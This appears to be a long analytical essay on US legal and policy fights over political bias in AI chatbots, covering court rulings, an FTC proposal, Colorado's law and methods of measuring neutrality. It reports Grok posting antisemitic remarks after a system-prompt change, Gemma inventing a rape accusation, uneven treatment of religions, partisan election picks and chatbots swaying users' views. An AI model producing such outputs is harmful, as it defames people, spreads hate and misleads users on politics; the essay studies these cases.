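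A court would probably treat a company's decision to change all its models as a way to save money, not as something the government compelled. The effect on private users could still be large if federal contracts are worth enough. That would be a good reason to write narrow contracts even if the Constitution doesn't require them.

### Are a model's answers speech?

The free-speech objection assumes that the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which held that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Public Knowledge and its partners reason that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and fine-tunes a model. They also cite *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which a federal judge in New York held that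 the First Amendment protected a Chinese search engine's results from a lawsuit by activists who accused the company of hiding writing about democracy in China.

Other judges have been more hesitant. The majority in *Moody* did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are protected speech, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company expresses anything when it leaves the choice to an AI system. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information.

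Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has brought several speech cases, but they have resolved few legal questions. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law* notes that a federal court refused in March 2026 to block a California law on disclosing training data. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI also failed to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, mainly because it had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

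The argument for First Amendment protection is strongest when a developer deliberately decides how its model should discuss a subject, and weakest when a political lean comes from the training text without anyone choosing it. This is a problem for Trump's order, which targets deliberate slant. Users' right to receive information would cover a model's answers whether or not the slant was deliberate.

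### The Anthropic rulings

In 2026 two federal courts ruled on what actions the government can take against a supplier that refuses its terms. The dispute concerned limits on military use and a company's public criticism of the government, not the political content of a model's answers.

The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to go further. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

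In August Judge Rita Lin of the California district court found that this was unlawful retaliation for speech. She accepted that the department could choose another vendor. But officials had also shut Anthropic out of the whole government and required other companies to boycott it, which she considered an exercise of sovereign power rather than a buyer's. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the department had complained in its own memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test that courts apply when the government acts as a contracting party.

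In September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite conclusion about the cause when it reviewed the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a separate statute. In the majority opinion, which Reason excerpted, Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he saw "no causal connection between the two". Anthropic had argued for safety limits since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted against it only after negotiations over the contract term failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, and did not address the speech question.

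Some of the disagreement arose because the courts were reviewing partly different actions. The refused term is a good explanation for the department's decision to buy elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why a contractor could not use Claude for civilian work. Lin's account of that restriction is more convincing.

Under either ruling, a vendor that refuses to sign a neutrality clause can lose the sale. Katsas's reasoning may let the government go further when officials can link the refused term to national security. If a company that refused a clause could also lose its other customers, a procurement condition would start to work like a general mandate.

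Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

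### Pressure without a contract

The purchasing defense doesn't apply when officials complain about chatbots the government isn't buying. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to AI companies based on a test by a conservative website, which asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that placing Trump last might be a deceptive business practice under state law. One letter went to Microsoft, although its chatbot had declined to produce a ranking.

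A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to see what fact the companies could have misrepresented. Missouri had also recently taken the other side of the argument when it sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs in that case had not shown standing to sue. The same year, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court held unanimously that officials may criticize speech but may not threaten legal consequences to make a company suppress it. Bailey's letters came close to such a threat, since he had the power to sue and was demanding internal records.

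Some complaints by lawmakers have a better basis. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told Google that its Gemma model had invented a rape accusation against her, and called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google withdrew Gemma from its public testing site within days. A fabricated crime is a false statement of fact, and a person can sue over it under defamation law without any rule about ideology. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for records of Biden officials' contacts with them about AI. He was looking for evidence of jawboning, but a company that receives such a letter from a powerful committee may still wonder which answers would please the chair.

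### The FTC's deception theory

Bailey's idea that political slant can deceive consumers became a federal proposal in July 2026. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their models' outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives". Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

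Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the agency's reasoning. Companies explicitly or implicitly present their models as tools meant to give accurate answers, and users reasonably rely on this. A company that secretly trains a model for some other goal therefore misleads users, which violates the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's example is a developer that alters factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limitations, would not count as deception by themselves. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but disclosing them in the fine print of its terms of service would not be enough.

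In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, points out that the FTC's theory covers companies' statements about their models, not the models' output. Under Moriarty's reading, a company could openly sell a left-wing chatbot. That part of the theory is ordinary advertising law. But the FTC also finds an implied promise of neutrality in the idea of an AI system, so a company that never advertised neutrality might still need a disclaimer.

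Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the proposal would make the FTC a judge of accuracy. They wrote that a raw model is not very useful until a developer fine-tunes it, so there is no unaltered version for the FTC to use as a standard. They compared the policy to an agency ordering any newspaper it considered ideological to print a warning. They regard the disclaimer as compelled speech because a company would have to say that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. They also noted that the FTC cited no survey of what consumers expect, and that the companies quoted in its own footnotes make different promises. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic sells Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

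Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. That would be enough if a company advertised a nonpartisan chatbot and secretly instructed it to favor one party, because the system prompt would prove the deception and nobody would have to decide which party was right. But most cases would be harder, and the critics are right about the broader version of the theory that would cover them. A developer that trains a model to avoid ethnic stereotypes may believe that this makes the answers more accurate, and the FTC would have to decide what an accurate answer is before calling this distortion. The agency's references to "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'" also suggest which political views it would examine first.

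Narrower rules have been proposed, such as requiring companies to publish their system prompts. Because a system prompt already exists, a company can publish it without having to describe its own values.

The FTC stopped taking comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, though it would warn companies what the FTC might sue over.

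### Colorado, where the sides reverse

The FTC's main example of a state law that distorts AI is Colorado's. In 2024 Colorado required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Developers had to explain publicly how they tested for bias and report discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) gives the penalty as $20,000 per violation.

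xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. It accused Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, but it took up only one of xAI's constitutional claims, and not the one about free speech. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". This, it argued, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

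Colorado presents the law as a ban on discrimination. The state would say that a bank has no free-speech right to unlawfully reject Black applicants, even if it uses a program to do so. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), observing that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. xAI's claim is stronger for chatbots, because the 2024 law exempted those that merely answer questions only if their use policies prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. That condition put pressure on what chatbots could say.

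Colorado did not press this defense for long. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had his own reservations about the law, agreed not to enforce it while legislators considered a replacement. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that a magistrate judge, at the joint request of all sides, suspended penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion to block the law. On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Moriarty notes that the new law measures AI systems against existing civil rights statutes. The suit was still open in October, when *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the state would hold a hearing on the new law's rules later that month. It's unclear how much of xAI's case can survive the repeal.

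Few of the parties have a principle that fits both Colorado's law and the federal actions. If designing a model is protected expression, as xAI argues, then the FTC's broad theory fails along with Colorado's law. The Justice Department avoids a direct contradiction by relying on equal protection, but it also accused Colorado of forcing models to "promote ideological bias", while the FTC proposes to decide which outputs are ideological. Civil liberties groups also have a problem, because if every choice in building a model is expression, a duty to remove racial bias from a hiring program restricts expression too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more consistent. It faulted state AI laws on free-speech grounds and also urged the FTC to show restraint.

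A better rule would distinguish decisions from opinions. A government could regulate how employers and banks use AI to make decisions about people, and punish false claims that companies make to sell AI, but it could not tell a company which opinions its model may express to the public. This rule would permit most of Colorado's law but not the condition on chatbots' use policies. The FTC could act against a secretly partisan system prompt but could not demand a disclaimer from every developer that cares about equity. The rule would bar Bailey's letters but allow Trump's order as long as agencies applied it only to what they buy. The exemption for diversity programs raises a separate question about equal treatment.

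The distinction is hardest to apply when a recruiter asks a general chatbot to compare two applicants. The reply is an opinion for the recruiter to consider, but it may also determine which applicant gets the job.

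## Whether political neutrality can be defined and measured

Trump's order and the contract clauses that follow from it assume that someone can tell a neutral model from a slanted one. But people use the word "neutral" for at least four different things, and a model often can't satisfy all of them in one answer. Suppose a user asks whether immigration increases crime in the United States:

- If neutrality means equal treatment of opposed requests (even-handedness), one answer can't settle the matter. A tester has to request an essay arguing that immigration increases crime and another arguing that it doesn't, then compare them.
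- If it means balance, the model should give each side's arguments similar space.
- If it means refusing to take sides, the model can describe the dispute or decline to discuss it, but it must not give a verdict.
- If it means accuracy, the model should report that most US studies find lower rates of imprisonment among immigrants than among people born in the country.

The accurate answer helps the left here, but if the user asked whether nuclear power has killed more people than coal, the accurate answer would help the right.

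The order's truth-seeking principle calls for accuracy. Its neutrality principle comes closest to refusing to take sides, since it bans built-in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. The order doesn't require balance or even-handedness, yet the White House budget office suggested that agencies ask vendors for results from paired-prompt tests, which measure even-handedness. A model could therefore do well on such a test while violating the order, or do badly while complying with it.

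### Questionnaires

Many researchers give models political questionnaires written for people. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement with no neutral option, and the test places them on an economic axis and a social one.

Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the results depend heavily on how the test is given. Models gave different answers when the researchers stopped forcing them to pick an option, changed how they forced the choice, or paraphrased the statements. The answers changed again when the models could respond in their own words, as they would with a real user. A score near the center can also mislead. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that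 the smallest models score there because they barely respond to what the statements mean.

The direction of a model's political lean seems more reliable than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across many questionnaires.

The choice of country also affects whether a model seems neutral. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), every chatbot tested on a Danish election quiz came out at or left of the center. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish issues, then compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Most of the models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics.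 An American conservative might still find them left-wing, because Sweden's main parties all accept publicly funded health care.

### Ratings by people of both parties

Another approach is to let readers judge. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces the summary of a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, producing 180,126 ratings. Raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that raters considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and raters saw less slant.

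Because the parties agree, the result is hard to dismiss as conservative grievance. But raters can't always separate slant from unwelcome facts. Someone who wrongly believes that immigrants commit more crime may call an accurate answer biased. The researchers limited this problem by choosing topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values. An agency would also need to test models on factual questions, where this method could reward a model for telling people what they already believe.

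In June 2026 the Washington Post reused the approach's questions but classified the arguments in each answer instead of asking the public. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time, while OpenAI's model gave exclusively right-leaning arguments in just one answer. AInauten, in a summary under the same title, reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments and that the Post limited answers to 30 words. A limit that short may lead a model to omit one side, though Gemini usually included both.

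### Paired prompts

Paired prompts measure even-handedness directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 received matching requests to criticize Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, including abuse by clergy, colonialism and resistance to science, and concluded that the religion had "repeatedly become a tool for control". For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", offered to criticize particular laws and extremist movements, and reminded the user that nearly two billion Muslims hold widely varying beliefs.

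Either answer could look reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that the user got more help in one than in the other. The framing also differs, because the model attributed Christianity's harms to the religion itself but Islam's mostly to governments, movements and interpretations.

Phan and colleagues use an AI judge to score models separately on help and framing. A model that hedges on everything can score well on framing but be useless, while one that adopts whatever slant the user's request invites can score well on help but mislead both sides. None of the leading models they list scored above 48% on framing.

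Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and got much higher scores than Phan and colleagues did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The two tests covered different model versions, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Phan and colleagues' judge looked for 38 manipulation techniques, while Anthropic's grader compared depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that fewer models would pass if it checked more dimensions. A contract that required "90% even-handedness" would therefore mean little unless it named the test.

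| Developer | Anthropic: even-handedness, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues: consistent framing, May 2026 | Schaul: arguments presented, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 38% | GPT-5.5: left only in 80% of answers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: both sides in over 90% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 25% | Grok 4.3: left only more often than right only |

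Google's models did better than OpenAI's on all three tests, but xAI's came near the top of one and at the bottom of another.

Someone also has to decide which requests are opposites. A developer could defend treating Islam with extra care by arguing that American Muslims are a small minority who face hostility. And if a tester asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and for evidence that they don't, an accurate model should not give equally strong answers.

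### Where a left lean comes from

Chatbots' left lean probably comes partly from their training text. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left on many questions because it was trained on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model, Arya, on "conservative principles", but in the Post's test Arya argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right.

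Fine-tuning seems to add to models' political lean. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes research by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who compared models' answers with opinion surveys. Models refined with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and higher-income people. This could be due to the raters' own opinions or the company's instructions to them.

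Training for accuracy may have a similar effect. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT trained reward models, which score a model's answers during fine-tuning, to rate true statements above false ones. The reward models then rated left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, most strongly on climate, energy and labor unions. This doesn't prove that the left-leaning statements on those subjects are more accurate, because the reward models started from language models that had been trained on a great deal of political text.

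Nobody has established how much each cause contributes, so it's also unclear how much of the lean Trump's ban on intentional slant would cover.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Its grader checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Emotional liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than emotional conservative ones did.

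OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. This conflicts less with the Post's 80% than it appears to, because OpenAI counted every response, including recipes and computer code, while the Post asked only about politics. OpenAI's figure is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers political questions.

Anthropic's policy is that Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions and be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. It pursues this through Claude's system prompt and by rewarding suitable answers during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals of political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In the Post's test a few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning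 arguments 43% of the time. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask, while the Post's measures which side the model presents when nobody has asked for one.

Both companies designed their own tests and used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its 2025 results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdict on 92% of pairs. Human graders doing similar work agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Graders that usually agree can still make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

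Google says Gemini should follow users' directions and not add its own political opinions unless they ask for them. Since 2024, Google has also limited what Gemini says about elections. Those limits avoid some bias but also withhold ordinary civic information.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove this bias. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7% for the previous version. Anthropic's test found a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4, the highest of any model it compared. Both figures could be correct because the tests used different prompts, but a government that accepted vendors' own results would be comparing numbers that don't measure the same thing.

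### Grok and deliberate correction

Elon Musk promoted Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots. In early July 2025, after Musk complained that Grok repeated mainstream media views, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt. In the new version, xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network.

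xAI removed the line about political incorrectness and apologized. It blamed a separate set of instructions, active for about 16 hours, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Under those instructions, extremist posts could draw extremist replies.

Six days after the outburst, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September 2025 the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency. The budget office didn't tell agencies how to apply the order until December, so these deals aren't evidence that Grok had passed a neutrality test.

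Grok differed from its rivals in independent tests, but the size of the difference varied. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that Grok was the only one whose answers shifted noticeably as Washington's politics changed. In the Swedish study, Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left on average.

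Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and so didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Forcing a choice can also turn a slight preference into nearly unanimous answers. Grok was searching the web as well, and 39% of its answers drew on results that included a Christian conservative voter guide, so its choice of sources may account for some of the split.

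Grok's history shows that a developer who changes a model's instructions may not be able to confine the effect. An instruction about attitude affects answers on every subject, including ones its author never considered. Grok's history is much weaker evidence that deliberate correction must fail, because Grok was replying publicly to provocative posts on X and xAI's safeguards were poor. Phan and colleagues got better results by training a small model for consistency instead of the opposite lean. Using about 1,000 prompts, they raised its framing score from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. An AI judge assigned those scores, but the improvement carried over to tests the researchers hadn't used in training.

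### Approximations, disclosure and choice

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no correction could make a model fully neutral. Moderate positions are still political, and staying silent tends to favor whichever side is stronger. The ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the effects of an answer are uncertain.

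They also give the main reply, which follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so a developer can approximate it even if perfect neutrality is out of reach. A model might refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Each approach has a drawback. Refusal withholds useful information, for example, and presenting every view can make a weak claim look respectable. The right choice depends on the question. "Where can I vote?" needs a plain answer, but people disagree about whether a model should answer "Is climate change caused by human activity?" with the scientific finding or a survey of opinions.

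The reply is sound within limits, since people do not reject fair trials just because no judge is perfectly impartial. It supports asking vendors for reasonable efforts toward neutrality, but not a clause that makes them guarantee it. It also leaves open who decides which views are "reasonable". If a government decided, it would gain considerable power over political debate.

Disclosure avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require agreement on what neutral means. Because xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, outsiders were able to find the line about political incorrectness. Fisher and colleagues propose going further with a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings by subject and country. However, they cite evidence that biased models can sway even people who know about the bias. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots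 swayed people's political views* describes an experiment in which both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the side their chatbot favored.

User choice would let people pick a model that suits them, or consult several. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings within one product for tone and standing instructions, which it says "don't change the facts". Personal settings respect users' wishes but may leave them hearing mostly their own opinions. Choice among companies could expose them to more disagreement, though Andrew Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, worries that it could instead produce a media system controlled by billionaires.

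Until recently most models leaned the same way, so switching between them made little difference. The midterm test suggests that this is changing, at least when researchers force the models to choose. Grok and GPT agreed on fewer than one race in ten, but a voter who consulted only one of them could not have known that they disagreed.
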